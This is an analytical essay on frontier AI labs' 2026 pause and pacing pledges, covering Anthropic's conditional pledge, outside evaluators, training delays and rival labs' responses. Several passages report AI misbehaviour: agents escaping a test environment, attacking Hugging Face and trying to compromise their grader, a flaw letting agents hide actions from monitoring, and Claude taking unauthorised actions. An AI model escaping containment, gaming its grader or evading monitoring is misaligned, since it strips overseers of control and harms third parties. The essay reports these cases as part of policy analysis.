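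Holden Karnofsky, who led the rewrite at Anthropic, answered the charge of a broken promise in his essay *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*. He wrote that Anthropic could always revise the policy and had always warned that it might drop key commitments if other developers did not keep similar ones. But he conceded that people could easily have believed Anthropic was binding itself to pause, and that Anthropic was responsible for this impression.

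Commenters on the LessWrong post *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* argued over an earlier essay about such commitments. The essay said that a developer would delay "if needed" until safeguards were ready. One commenter thought it would be "kinda weird" to read that as silently making an exception for cases where other groups were not delaying. Another pointed out that the essay also discussed escape clauses.

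Karnofsky is right that the policy allowed Anthropic to lower its safeguards, but that exception was in a footnote, while the promise to pause was in the body of the document. The critics are therefore right that a reader would have taken the policy as a promise to pause, and anyone who joined or defended the company because of that promise had reason to feel misled. The conditional pause pledges that lab leaders now make could disappoint people in the same way if the headline leaves out a similar exception.

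### How one release could loosen three policies

Loosening clauses also interact. Suppose labs A, B and C each require their safeguards to block 90 per cent of dangerous requests before they release a high-risk model. Under a clause like OpenAI's, each lab may lower this requirement if a rival releases such a model with weaker safeguards, as long as it stays more protective than that rival. Each lab builds its safeguards with its own tests in mind, so its model scores ten points higher on those tests than on the other labs' tests.

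Developer A releases a model that blocks 90 per cent on its own tests, as its policy requires. Developer B tests the model and finds that it blocks only 80 per cent. B then invokes its clause, lowers its own requirement to 85 per cent, five points above the score it gave A, and releases a model that just meets it. Developer C tests B's model, also finds a lower score than B reported, and lowers its own requirement in the same way.

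| | Rival's score on this lab's tests | This lab's requirement | Score other labs give its model |
|---|---|---|---|
| A releases first | – | 90 | 80 |
| B responds to A | 80 | 85 | 75 |
| C responds to B | 75 | 80 | 70 |
| A responds to C | 70 | 75 | 65 |

All three labs have now loosened their safeguards, including A, which had followed its original policy when it released the first model. Each lab confirmed that its rival had weaker safeguards, announced the change, and kept safeguards it believed were stronger than the rival's. Each could also argue that its own step added little to the overall risk because a model with weaker safeguards was already on the market. The labs can argue this because each compares its step with the situation just before it. If they had to compare with the situation before A's release, the last step would count as a drop of 15 points.

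If labs overrate their own safeguards by *b* points and stay *m* points above the rival they are responding to, the requirement falls by *b* − *m* points each time, which here is 10 − 5 = 5. With a margin of 10, B would have had to keep its requirement at 90, and the chain would have ended there. A single outside body testing all the models would also have prevented the fall, because B would have seen A's score as 90 and had no reason to respond.

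Real clauses allow a company to loosen its requirements but do not oblige it to, so any of the three labs could have ended the chain by keeping its requirement unchanged. Better safeguards can also spread between labs, and Anthropic's promise to match a competitor's improvements is meant to ensure that they do. But the promise covers only improvements that Anthropic can make as cheaply as the competitor did, and Anthropic can keep releasing models while it catches up.

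## Anthropic's June 2026 pledge to slow down if others verifiably do

Three months after withdrawing its promise to pause alone, Anthropic said it expected to pause if its rivals did. The pledge comes at the end of Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, a 4 June 2026 essay by Marina Favaro and Jack Clark of the Anthropic Institute, a research body the company had set up in March.

Most of the essay is about how much of Anthropic's own work Claude now does. In May 2026 Claude wrote more than 80 per cent of the code the company merged. The typical engineer merged eight times as much code per day as in 2024, though Favaro and Clark concede that this overstates the gain in productivity. They think the trend could lead to recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems design and build their own successors without human work. Rare faults in today's models might then compound from one generation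 to the next "until we lose control of them".

### Two conditions and an expectation

Favaro and Clark want the world to have the option of slowing or pausing frontier development. They write that the Institute will help build systems that would let developers check that their rivals had stopped. If such systems existed, "we expect that we would slow down or temporarily pause", as long as other developers at or near the frontier verifiably did so too.

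The pledge therefore has two conditions. Someone has to build a way to verify a slowdown, and Anthropic's rivals have to verifiably slow down. The second condition includes the first, but Anthropic can work on verification without waiting for anyone.

"We expect" makes the pledge a forecast of Anthropic's own behaviour. If its rivals stopped and it kept training, it could say it had predicted wrongly, which is less embarrassing than breaking a promise. Its commitments to preparatory work are worded more firmly and do not depend on what rivals do. The Institute "will conduct research" on verification, and the company will organise discussions with governments and other labs and publish the results.

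The promised action is also vague, since a company could claim to have slowed down by starting its next training run two weeks late. It is unclear, too, how many rivals must join. Favaro and Clark write that a meaningful pause would need "multiple well-resourced labs" in multiple countries to agree to stop under the same conditions. That is easier to achieve than Hassabis's pause by every company and country, and a common agreement would keep labs from waiting for one another. But it does not settle whether Anthropic would feel free to continue if five labs stopped and xAI did not.

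The pledge has no date and no named judge. Favaro and Clark acknowledge such gaps, writing that a credible pause has to specify what triggers it, what lifts it and who adjudicates, but they don't specify these themselves. One lab can't settle the terms for everybody, but Anthropic could have made an opening offer by publishing the terms it would accept.

Goldstein (2026), in *Why Anthropic Is Sounding the Alarm on the Next Generation of AI*, points out that Anthropic's essay never mentions China, and he thinks a global pause is out of reach without it. At Davos in January, Amodei had given competition from "geopolitical adversaries" as his reason for not slowing down. A Chinese developer could not tell from the June pledge whether Anthropic counted it as "near the frontier", or whether its own restraint would make any difference.

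### Why Anthropic would not go first

Favaro and Clark write that one lab could pause immediately, but that this would accomplish much less than a mutual pause. A pause by one lab "would change who the front-runner is" without starting the wider deliberation they think is missing. They also warn that if a slowdown lets the least cautious developers catch up, everyone could end up less safe.

A company that pauses loses first place only if the pause lasts longer than its lead. Anthropic held back Mythos, a model unusually good at finding software vulnerabilities, from February to June 2026. Amodei later wrote that this had probably used up "a significant chunk of a several-month model lead" (quoted in Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*). So Anthropic could apparently hold a model back for four months and keep part of its lead. Halting training would probably shrink the lead more than delaying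 a release did.

The argument also assumes that the new front-runner would be less careful. Anthropic no doubt believes this of its rivals, but they may believe the same of Anthropic. *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?* (Felstead, 2026) notes that if each lab thinks it is more careful than its competitors, each concludes that it should keep going.

Favaro and Clark are pessimistic about verification, on which their pledge depends. They write that training runs are easier to hide than missile silos, that the inputs have many other uses, and that a developer that continues in secret could take the lead. Even detecting a breach, which they call a lower standard than verifying compliance, is much harder than with other technologies. They think verification is possible in principle, and cite the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty of 1987, under which the United States and the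 Soviet Union gave up a class of missiles and inspected each other's sites. But such arrangements took decades to build, they write, and "We don't have that long." If they are right, nobody will meet the pledge's conditions in time unless verification develops much faster for AI than it did for missiles.

### What OpenAI proposed

A day earlier, Anthropic's chief rival, OpenAI, had proposed a different approach in *A blueprint for democratic governance of frontier AI* (2026). It called for a US national framework with a government body, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, as the main safety institution. On 8 June OpenAI moved closer to Anthropic's position. In *Built for broad benefit* (2026), Sam Altman and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, wrote that an international organisation should coordinate the leading AI efforts and enable the world to act together, "including slowing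 frontier development when needed".

Anthropic's and OpenAI's statements overlap less than Gizmodo's *OpenAI Joins Anthropic in Call for International AI Watchdog* suggested when it treated them as a shared call for a slowdown.

| | Anthropic, 4 June | OpenAI, 8 June |
|---|---|---|
| Trigger | Other developers at or near the frontier slow or pause | "When needed" |
| Evidence | Verification systems that do not yet exist | None named |
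| Promised action | Anthropic expects to slow or temporarily pause | None by OpenAI itself |
| End of the pause | None named | None named, though the aim is to let safety "keep pace" |
| Judge | None named | Presumably the international organisation |

OpenAI proposed an institution that could act as judge, which Anthropic's pledge lacked, but did not say what OpenAI itself would do. In the same post, Altman and Pachocki listed an automated AI researcher as one of their three main goals and said AI systems might do a significant fraction of OpenAI's research by March 2028. They argued that alignment, the work of making AI systems pursue the goals people intend, could not advance quickly enough without AI help. OpenAI was therefore speeding up the process that Anthropic wanted the option to slow, and Anthropic was speeding it up too.

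In May, OpenAI's head of global affairs, Chris Lehane, said the company would support a US-led global AI governance body with China as a member, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Floats Idea of Global AI Governance Body With US, China* (2026). SiliconANGLE's *Sam Altman calls for US-led international forum to set global AI standards* (2026) reported that in July Altman proposed a US-led forum that would give nations and companies that follow its rules access to AI. That access would give countries without a frontier lab a reason to join, whereas Anthropic's pledge offers rivals only its own slowdown in return for theirs.

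### The share listing

Many commentators were more interested in Anthropic's finances. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic warns AI could soon build itself without human involvement*, noted that the company had just filed confidentially to go public and had overtaken OpenAI as the most valuable AI lab, at $965 billion. Some observers suspected Anthropic of stirring up hype. In Scientific American's *Anthropic warns AI could soon start improving itself. Critics aren’t convinced*, Noah Giansiracusa, a mathematician at Bentley University, said he didn't think Anthropic's statement was "a genuine call to slow down". Anthropic did not answer the magazine's questions about how a brake would work.

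*Why is Anthropic Calling for a Pause in Frontier Model R&D?* (2026), by researchers at Fudan University in Shanghai, notes that the figures Anthropic used to show that danger was near also showed investors how capable its models were. It criticizes Anthropic for urging competitors to halt while expressing "only a vague willingness to participate" itself. It also finds it contradictory that Anthropic released two new models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, five days after its essay.

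That last criticism is unfair, because Anthropic had said it would slow down only if others did, and they hadn't. The timing is more suspicious, but investors have reason to dislike a company that might stop developing its main product. The hype theory holds only if investors took the productivity figures seriously and the pledge lightly. They may well have, since the condition seemed unlikely to be met.

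The Fudan researchers also cite Holger Mueller, an analyst at Constellation Research, who asked whether Anthropic wanted to freeze the competition and protect its position. A mutual pause would keep the leaders ahead and make it harder for newcomers to compete. If Anthropic expects to benefit from a mutual pause, its motives are less noble, but it is also more likely to join one.

### Obstacles outside Anthropic's control

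Giansiracusa thought the condition hopeless whatever Anthropic's motives, even leaving China aside, because "Elon Musk would never slow down". The Fudan researchers found no agreed standards for verification and no independent body to carry it out, and they feared that models would advance by several generations while diplomats negotiated. In May the US Department of Defense had announced that eight technology companies, including OpenAI and Google, would deploy AI on its classified networks, which outsiders would find especially hard to inspect. The researchers also thought Anthropic a poor advocate, citing a *Financial Times* report that its engineers were helping the US National Security Agency with offensive cyber operations.

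Competition law could also stop willing American labs from pausing. Section 1 of the Sherman Act bans agreements that restrain trade, and US courts ordinarily condemn deals between competitors to limit output without considering the reasons for them. Felstead warns that a court might treat a joint pause as such a deal. He sees little risk if each lab decides for itself, a high risk in a formal agreement, and an intermediate risk if each lab signs a separate contract with a shared auditor who triggers the pauses. Commitments, verification and penalties make a pause effective, but they also help to prove that the labs had an agreement. A safety defence might fail, because the Supreme Court rejected a similar one from engineers who claimed that competing on price endangered the public. A law that obliged labs to stop at set thresholds would largely remove the problem, but Felstead saw no sign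 of one.

### The pledge as a standing excuse

Tech Trenches dismissed Anthropic's June 2026 pledge to slow down if its rivals verifiably did as one "that never has to be kept, because one of them never will". A company benefits from such a pledge immediately, when newspapers report that it wants a pause and worried customers and recruits think better of it. It has to slow down only if its rivals do, and it can see how unlikely that is.

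Suppose a mutual pause would cost a company 100, and the goodwill from pledging one is worth 5. If its rivals have a 2 per cent chance of meeting the condition, the pledge costs the company 2 on average, so it gains 3 by making it, even if it badly wants to avoid a pause. Such a company would lose by pledging only if the chance were above 5 per cent. Below that, the pledge doesn't help outsiders distinguish it from a company that wants to stop. A company willing to break its pledge would expect to lose even less by making it.

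A company can also keep the chance of having to act on its pledge low by requiring more rivals to join or demanding more certain proof, both of which sound responsible when the danger is catastrophic. It can leave others to build the verification tools. Its rivals can do the same, so Anthropic can point to OpenAI's training runs, OpenAI to Anthropic's, and both to China's, while all of them claim to favour a pause.

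The credit may also do harm, because legislators who believe the labs are ready to restrain each other have less reason to pass laws forcing them to. Gizmodo wrote in September that Anthropic's and OpenAI's calls for a slowdown made them look like champions of safety without "having to really take any meaningful initiative".

### What a public condition can do

In *The Capitalist's Conscience*, Ojha describes Anthropic as a company that wants everyone to stop but cannot go first. Ojha writes that this position looks ridiculous but is "basic game theory". In the prisoner's dilemma, only a conditional pledge gives a rival a reason to stop, so critics shouldn't treat the condition itself as a sign of bad faith.

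Anthropic's public condition also showed rivals what would be enough for it to slow down. Before June, another lab that wanted to pause could only guess whether Anthropic would join. Afterwards it knew that Anthropic would probably accept a verified slowdown by the developers near the frontier, without a treaty covering every country. It would have learned more if Anthropic had named those developers and said what evidence would count as verification.

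The best part of the defence is that the pledge creates work for Anthropic. Clark told the BBC that the AI industry "has a gas pedal, but it doesn't have a brake pedal", ThePrint reported. In his newsletter, he had already discussed a paper arguing that the infrastructure for a halt must exist before anyone needs it, and that international tracking of AI hardware should begin soon. Excuses usually depend on something outside the speaker's control, but Anthropic has said that it will help build the missing means of checking whether others have slowed down. If it succeeds, its own excuse will be harder to use.

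### Four tests

A sincere pledger and one looking for an excuse can make the same promise, so outsiders have to judge them by what they do next. Four questions help to tell them apart:

1. Does the pledger narrow the condition over time? A company that wants a pause has a reason to make the condition easier to meet, for example by naming fewer rivals or accepting good evidence in place of certainty. A company that wants an excuse does better to leave the condition vague or add to it.
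2. Does it pay to make the condition checkable? Suppose better verification would raise the chance of a mutual pause from 2 to 10 per cent. In the example above, the average cost of the pledge would rise from 2 to 10, well above the 5 gained in goodwill. A reluctant company would therefore not want to help, even if the work itself were free.
3. Does it act once the condition is met? This is the most direct evidence, but it comes last and may never come at all.
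4. Does it accept an outside judge? A company looking for an excuse would rather decide for itself whether its rivals have stopped.

A company can pass some of these tests with little real commitment. It could fund verification research that never produces a usable tool, or accept a judge it expects to be lenient. A careful developer could also fail one for a good reason, such as demanding stricter proof because the danger had grown.

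### Anthropic's record since June

Anthropic has partly dropped its condition for slowing down, but not its condition for pausing. In September its chief executive wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) that "We must slow the pace" of improvement, and in November he delayed a training run without waiting for rivals. But *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (Ortutay, 2026) reports that he also wrote in November that stopping or pausing AI development was "both infeasible and undesirable". "Infeasible" concerns whether the condition can be met, and the June essay was already pessimistic about that. "Undesirable" is harder to reconcile with the essay, which said that having the option to pause would be good for the world. Amodei may have meant a long or permanent halt, and a verified mutual pause would address one of his reasons, that authoritarian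 states must not build AI first. If he also meant a temporary pause, he has withdrawn that part of the pledge to "slow down or temporarily pause".

There is less evidence that Anthropic has paid for work on verification. In June it named no budget, partner or deadline for the work, and The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) noted that the company had promised to "take actions" without specifying them. In July Anthropic and OpenAI endorsed the employees' petition, which asked the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for slowing AI, according to The Next Web's *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI*. Amodei and Clark signed the petition. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network, who had spoken to many of the signatories, told Fortune (2026) that "they don't want a pause".

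Anthropic cannot inspect data centres in China, so it is reasonable for it to ask governments for help. But it could start by letting outsiders record how much of its own computing power goes into pretraining, and invite other labs to do the same. It can afford to, because it raised $81 billion when it listed its shares on 19 November. Amodei has come closest to suggesting this by proposing that every AI company host independent evaluators with "employee-like access". They would assess safety practices, but with that much access they could probably also tell whether a training run had started.

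Nobody has yet met the condition, so it is not known whether Anthropic would keep its pledge. Anthropic had a small chance to test the idea in the summer, when OpenAI paused some training for two weeks and Anthropic then revealed that it had paused the training of unreleased models for several weeks, as Nolan (2026) reported. Both were reacting to unauthorised actions by AI models, and according to Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026), "neither is stopping". Neither company appears to have offered to extend its pause if the other did the same and let someone check.

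Anthropic has been more willing to propose outside evaluators than to use them to decide its own pauses. In June it suggested that US rules require the largest developers to hire independent evaluators with no financial ties to them. According to The Decoder, the evaluators would be rated and assigned so that companies could not choose the most lenient. In November Amodei also called for mandatory testing by government agencies or organisations they license, and for rules to block the training of models whose capabilities exceed their safeguards. These evaluators could judge whether a model is dangerous, but could not establish whether a Chinese lab had stopped training.

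For now, Anthropic judges itself. Each team it reassigned during the summer had to meet security criteria, which the company announced in its own blog post, before going back to its usual work. Tech Trenches points out that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original start date of the training run it delayed in November, or will see the day the run begins. Amodei added in the same essay that Anthropic would stop if it no longer believed AI could be built safely. That promise doesn't depend on rivals, but Anthropic alone would again decide whether the condition had been met.

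## The pacing essays and Anthropic's six-week training delay

In the autumn of 2026 Anthropic let outside evaluators work inside the company and postponed training its next flagship model, without waiting for its rivals. If one lab's restraint can lead others to follow, the effect should be visible in the events of these months.

Both steps belong to a plan that Amodei set out on 12 September in *We Must Pace the Frontier*. He gave two reasons for slowing down. The first, he wrote, was that AI had advanced much faster since about the summer, mainly because it was increasingly helping to build its successors. The second was an incident at OpenAI in July. According to *AI Pacing Agreements*, a guide from the US law firm Holland & Knight, about 1,200 OpenAI agents escaped from the company's closed test environment. Hundreds attacked Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models,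 and tried to compromise the system that was grading them. Amodei feared that within six to twelve months a more capable swarm could take over the whole internet with a botnet, a network of hijacked computers.

He had seen little point in the pause campaigners wanted in 2023, because the models of the time were too weak for researchers to learn much from them about dangerous behaviour. Today's models can deceive and carry out cyberattacks, so researchers can study how models go wrong. He thought an extra year or two of this work could greatly reduce the risk.

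### What Anthropic did alone

Amodei wanted every frontier developer to give outside evaluators lasting, "employee-like" access. The evaluators would check that the company kept to its safety practices, report incidents and examine how it trained its models. He also wanted companies in democratic countries to agree on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress, and democratic governments to seek agreements with authoritarian ones at four levels, the last being a full pause. Anthropic committed only to giving evaluators this access.

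Letting evaluators in was a sensible place to start, because a lab loses little ground by doing so. Coordination needs willing rivals and a way round competition law. The New Indian Express' *Who gets to set AI’s speed?* reports that Amodei asked for an antitrust waiver so that labs could agree on limits to progress. Holland & Knight explain that existing law only partly protects companies that do research together, and suggest that Congress may need to add more protection.

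Amodei preferred regulation of all US frontier companies because it would bind the unwilling ones too. A law would also give them all the same starting date, so none would have to wait for another to go first. But laws take time, and The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development* quotes him as saying companies should work out voluntary standards in parallel.

Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, published on 30 November, explains why he thinks rivals would copy a voluntary step, describing a "Race to the Top". When a recruit joins Anthropic because of a responsible practice, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down. He says that once a few recruits have done so, those companies become much more interested in the practice. He admits that this works best for the leading company, and that leading also speeds up the whole field. Mowshowitz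 (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, objects that Anthropic therefore also draws others into racing to superintelligence, and that its safety practices are not good enough to make up for this.

Even on Amodei's account, rivals should be more likely to copy some practices than others. A rival will copy a practice if losing recruits would hurt it more than adopting the practice would. Rivals would therefore probably let in a few evaluators, but they probably wouldn't give up weeks of a lead that lasts only months.

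### What the other leaders promised

Sam Altman replied on the day the essay came out. Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan* reported that he agreed on the need to "pace the frontier" and said OpenAI would also give independent evaluators employee-like access. He did not make that access conditional on Google or xAI doing the same. He promised nothing on the pace itself, though he said OpenAI had been discussing it for weeks.

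Elon Musk replied, "Dario is right." He later added that research was unlikely to slow, but that companies could choose not to release new capabilities to the public. Withholding a model from the public would not slow self-improvement, one of Amodei's two worries, because the company could still use the model to help build the next one.

Demis Hassabis also expressed support within two days, but did not promise a change at Google DeepMind. Mark Zuckerberg, the head of Meta, was not among these early supporters but signed a weaker document at the end of the month. The endorsements contained only one specific promise, which concerned the step Anthropic had already taken.

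### Evaluators inside the labs

Anthropic moved first on this too. On 18 September it announced a partnership with the consulting firm Accenture, whose AI business Faculty would test Anthropic's models. According to The Straits Times' *Anthropic picks Accenture for in-house AI safety evaluation*, each company expected to invest at least $1 billion in the effort over five years. On the same day, more than 100 AI researchers, including Geoffrey Hinton, called for evaluators who were "meaningfully independent" of the labs. Accenture is an awkward choice by that standard because its investment in the joint project gives it a reason to keep Anthropic happy. Anthropic said that in the long term the funding should come from a common pool or from governments.

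Anthropic's arrangement with METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, is stronger. CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* reported on 15 October that six METR employees had Anthropic computers, office space and roughly the same access as the company's own risk assessment teams. They cannot see customer data, legally privileged information or the architecture of the models. Anthropic cannot veto METR's findings about risks, incidents and the company's practices. It can demand narrow redactions, but METR may publicly object to them.

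Critics also doubt METR's independence. The American Conservative's *Dario Amodei’s AI Cartel* points out that one of METR's funders is Open Philanthropy, which Anthropic's Holden Karnofsky co-founded. Karnofsky is married to Anthropic's president, Daniela Amodei, who is Dario's sister. METR says it takes no money from AI companies or their executives. The connection is a fair reason to want other evaluators alongside METR, but the right to publish without Anthropic's consent matters more, because it lets outsiders judge the work.

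OpenAI had run a small pilot review before Altman's promise. From 21 July to 11 August, METR and another non-profit, Redwood Research, each had one researcher inside the company, under escort and using OpenAI's devices. They found a flaw that agents could have used to hide hundreds of their actions from OpenAI's monitoring, according to The Straits Times' *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI’s AI monitoring system in pilot review*. OpenAI received a 61-page report, of which the public got a broad summary. The evaluators could not independently disclose what OpenAI had made them leave out.

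On 16 November, nine weeks after Altman's promise, OpenAI signed agreements with four organisations, including METR, giving each the access its evaluation needs. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reported that METR will examine OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, a later stage of training in which a model learns from rewards. Apollo Research, another non-profit, will have six people inside OpenAI for four months to find out whether models could secretly work against their developers. Apollo is allowed to explain how redactions affect its conclusions, an improvement on the pilot's terms. But it cannot publish what it learns from talking to employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it another way.

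These terms fall short of employee-like access, as Mowshowitz notes in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*. He calls the four organisations good choices and is glad that OpenAI signed them up voluntarily. He is concerned that OpenAI tied the agreements to a promise it had made at the White House and did not mention Altman's promise. OpenAI may still widen the access, but by early December it had only partly followed its rival's example.

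### The White House Accord

The White House promise dates from 29 September. President Trump had responded to Amodei's essay by calling fear of AI a "hoax" and saying that "whoever wins AI wins". He still invited the industry's leaders to Washington, where six of them signed a one-page White House Accord on Super Intelligence with him. The six were Amodei, Musk, Zuckerberg, Google's Sundar Pichai, OpenAI's president Greg Brockman and Jensen Huang of the chipmaker Nvidia, according to Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord*.

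The companies agreed to four layers of checks: internal controls on what their models can and will do, an internal team to check that the controls work, an independent external auditor or evaluator, and an independent board committee to oversee the rest. They also agreed to meet regularly to set standards. None of these commitments limits how fast anyone trains a new model. In a post reproduced in The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026), Zuckerberg called the Accord a "significant positive step" that should give people more confidence in the labs.

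CBS News' *Trump announces formation of AI "Super Intelligence Force"* reported that Trump described the Accord as "morally binding" and praised the companies for "self-policing". Nobody can enforce it in court. But it brought in companies that Amodei's essay had not persuaded, because they all signed together and none had to go first. The tradeoff was a weaker commitment, since an auditor who visits once a year could satisfy it.

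On 3 December officials met the signatory companies, which agreed to hire an external auditor and form their internal teams by 31 December 2026, and to have minimum internal standards in place by 31 January 2027, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026). They "will aim" to have a board committee review their compliance by the January date. Outsiders can see whether a company has named an auditor by New Year, which gives them more to check than they had in September.

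Some observers also hoped that the Accord would let the labs agree on more than audits. In *AI #188*, Mowshowitz took it as a go-ahead for them to meet and settle safety standards. But the Accord is unenforceable and doesn't change competition law, and Holland & Knight lists private lawsuits among the risks of a joint slowdown, so a lab that wanted to slow its training still had to do it alone.

### The second essay and its waiting periods

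In the autumn, Anthropic moved the start of pretraining for its next generation of models from November to January because it had decided that they needed better security and alignment than it could then provide. It will wait longer if it isn't satisfied by then. Amodei announced this on 30 November. Lotz (2026) reported in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* that no incident had prompted the delay.

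Anthropic used the delay to reassign staff to safety and related work. It had already moved dozens of technical staff, mainly from teams that make models more capable, and was moving more than 100 others, according to Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026). It also began to confine the training of its most sensitive models to computing clusters with tightly restricted access.

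Amodei also announced a second restriction. After Anthropic finishes training a model that advances the frontier, it will wait 14 days before using that model for research on making future models more capable. Safety and security work is exempt. He presents this as an experiment and wants Congress to require every frontier developer to wait 60 to 90 days, with a government agency able to extend the wait. He compares the wait to a control rod, which keeps a nuclear reactor from running out of control.

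The wait limits how often AI can improve itself. If each generation must wait 90 days before helping to build the next, a lab can complete at most about four generations a year, however quickly its AI works. A 60-day wait allows six, and Anthropic's 14 days would allow 26. No lab is near 26 generations a year, so for now the 14-day rule can delay Anthropic by at most two weeks per generation, and probably less, because its researchers can keep using the previous model. A wait of 60 to 90 days would start to limit labs sooner.

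Both versions leave gaps. A lab could release many small improvements, none large enough to count as a new frontier model. Anthropic also decides for itself which research counts as safety work, as Tech Trenches points out, and the same experiment can often serve both safety and capabilities research. Evaluators inside the company could check how it classifies research, which is one reason Amodei's legislative plan requires them.

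The plan would also require developers to assess risks before they train a model or use it internally, and would let states pass stricter laws. Brivael Le Pogam, who co-founded an AI video company, complained that Amodei said a lot about controlling AI but nothing about controlling the officials who could shut it down. He also thought that established labs would write the rules, according to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026). The American Conservative makes the same charge of a cartel. The worry is serious for licences and audits, which a rich company can afford more easily than a new one. But the 14-day wait binds only the developer that advances the frontier, so a follower loses nothing and can catch up a little.

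Amodei avoided calling any of this a pause, which he described in the same essay as "infeasible and undesirable". In September he had put a full pause at the top of his ladder of agreements with China. Over the same weeks his domestic plan had grown stricter, and it now let the government block a training run. He seems to have become more willing to let a regulator stop a particular model and less willing to discuss a pause by everyone.

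### OpenAI's answer

OpenAI replied within hours but did not announce a delay of its own. Its *People must remain in control of the future*, a statement by Altman and Brockman, proposes "evolving limits" on how smart superintelligence becomes relative to people. Developers would have to show that their safeguards were good enough before passing each capability threshold, and the limits could rise as safety methods and human abilities improved. The first threshold would depend on whether people can still monitor what a model is doing. OpenAI added that it would "rather never build superintelligence" than build it in a way that surrendered human control.

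OpenAI would set the thresholds mainly by perplexity, which measures how badly a model predicts the next word of a text. A model that always gives the correct word a probability of one in eight has a perplexity of 8, and a better model scores lower. In November OpenAI published how its models' perplexity had improved over time, although the figures could help competitors. Amodei welcomed this as a step towards a common measure.

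Because perplexity is a single number, two labs could use it for a mutual limit, each promising not to go below a certain value unless the other did. They would need to run the same test, since the number depends on the test text and on how a model divides text into pieces. OpenAI's Jakub Pachocki acknowledged that the figures are hard to compare between labs and don't reflect the gains from teaching a model to reason step by step. A lab could therefore keep to a perplexity limit and still make its models much more capable after pretraining.

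Diario TI's *OpenAI propone limitar cuánto puede superar la IA a las personas* notes that OpenAI did not say where the first limit should lie, who would verify it or what would happen to a lab that broke it. Amodei wants the law to decide these questions, whereas OpenAI would leave them to an agreement among the labs. OpenAI also did not say whether it would respect a limit that its rivals refused to accept. NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* (2026) reported that Altman called the proposal "a high-level idea".

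### What the delay cost

Amodei called six weeks "very substantial" in a race where the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. If Anthropic's lead is three months, six weeks is nearly half of it. The delay probably set Anthropic back by less than six weeks, though. Smaller research projects continued, and UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026) reports that Amodei admitted the company would make up some of the lost time.

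Anthropic also kept selling new models, releasing Claude Opus 5.5 on 22 September and Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 on 9 November, ten days before its shares began trading. However, it put general releases of new frontier models on hold until it could detect misuse better. Tech Trenches reports that the share price rose by about 7 per cent on the morning of the announcement, but this is weak evidence of what investors thought of it, because index funds had to buy the shares that day. Shares in software firms such as Salesforce and Adobe fell after Amodei wrote elsewhere in the essay that Anthropic was replacing outside software with its own.

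Anthropic had already disclosed the delay in its prospectus, the document in which a company describes itself to investors before selling shares. It filed the prospectus on 26 October, and Tech Trenches found a statement there that the company had "recently" decided to delay pretraining a new model "for more than a month" to protect its weights from theft. The weights are the numbers a model learns in training, and anyone who steals them has the model. The statement appeared among the risk factors, next to a warning that safety measures could slow Anthropic down relative to its competitors.

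The earlier disclosure makes the announcement less impressive as news, since investors could have read about the delay five weeks before Amodei presented it as a demonstration of principle. It also makes the delay more believable, because a company can be sued for a false statement in a prospectus. Anthropic disclosed the delay before the original November date, so it could not have invented it afterwards to explain a missed schedule. As far as Tech Trenches describes it, though, the prospectus mentioned only theft. The essay added better alignment, which matters more to the case for pacing.

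Outsiders still cannot tell how much of the delay was voluntary. Commenting on StanislavKrym's LessWrong post *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (2026), one reader wondered whether Anthropic had just finished pretraining other models and would have spent the time on later stages of training anyway. Another answered that somebody would blow the whistle if the company were using the delay as cover. That is plausible, because many employees must know when a run of this size is due to start. METR's staff are even better placed to check and report this, because they could compare the plans from before the decision with what Anthropic does in January, and Anthropic has given up the right to veto what they publish about its practices.

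Anthropic's rivals carried on. OpenAI released two models in November, Astra 6.2 and Sol 6.2, according to Mowshowitz's *AI #196*. Google released four Gemini 4 models between mid-October and 18 November, according to Freedom Bunker. These releases are weak evidence, because the companies had trained the models earlier, and a lab that decided in October to postpone its next run would still have had finished models to release. OpenAI's statement on the day of the essay is stronger evidence. The company had a clear opportunity to announce a delay and proposed a metric instead.

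Anthropic had given OpenAI little reason to do more. By delaying training immediately, Anthropic showed that it would give up some of its lead for better security. But its date for resuming depends on its own progress, so OpenAI could expect Anthropic to start in January whether or not OpenAI slowed down. In the prisoner's dilemma, this was an unconditional move, and the best reply to an unconditional move is to race. Anthropic could have offered to wait six more weeks if OpenAI and Google postponed their next runs and let METR verify the delay. Its lawyers would probably have objected, since such a public offer looks much more like the start of an agreement between competitors than a company's decision about its own schedule does.

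### OpenAI's own pauses

OpenAI had stopped work more than once that year, and arguably gave up more than Anthropic. Holland & Knight write that after the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI paused reinforcement learning, slowed its broader development and suspended work on its next Astra model. In September it paused the training and evaluation of its most capable models. It then withdrew the planned GPT-6.1 Astra because of alignment failures, according to Mowshowitz.

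Both of OpenAI's pauses followed trouble with its own agents. A company whose agents have just broken into someone else's systems has to find out why, even if it has no interest in a slower race, so these pauses are weak evidence of whether OpenAI would stop when nothing had gone wrong. Anthropic's delay is better evidence that a company would stop in that situation, if Anthropic's account is accurate, although it had disclosed break-ins by its own models in the summer and may have had them in mind.

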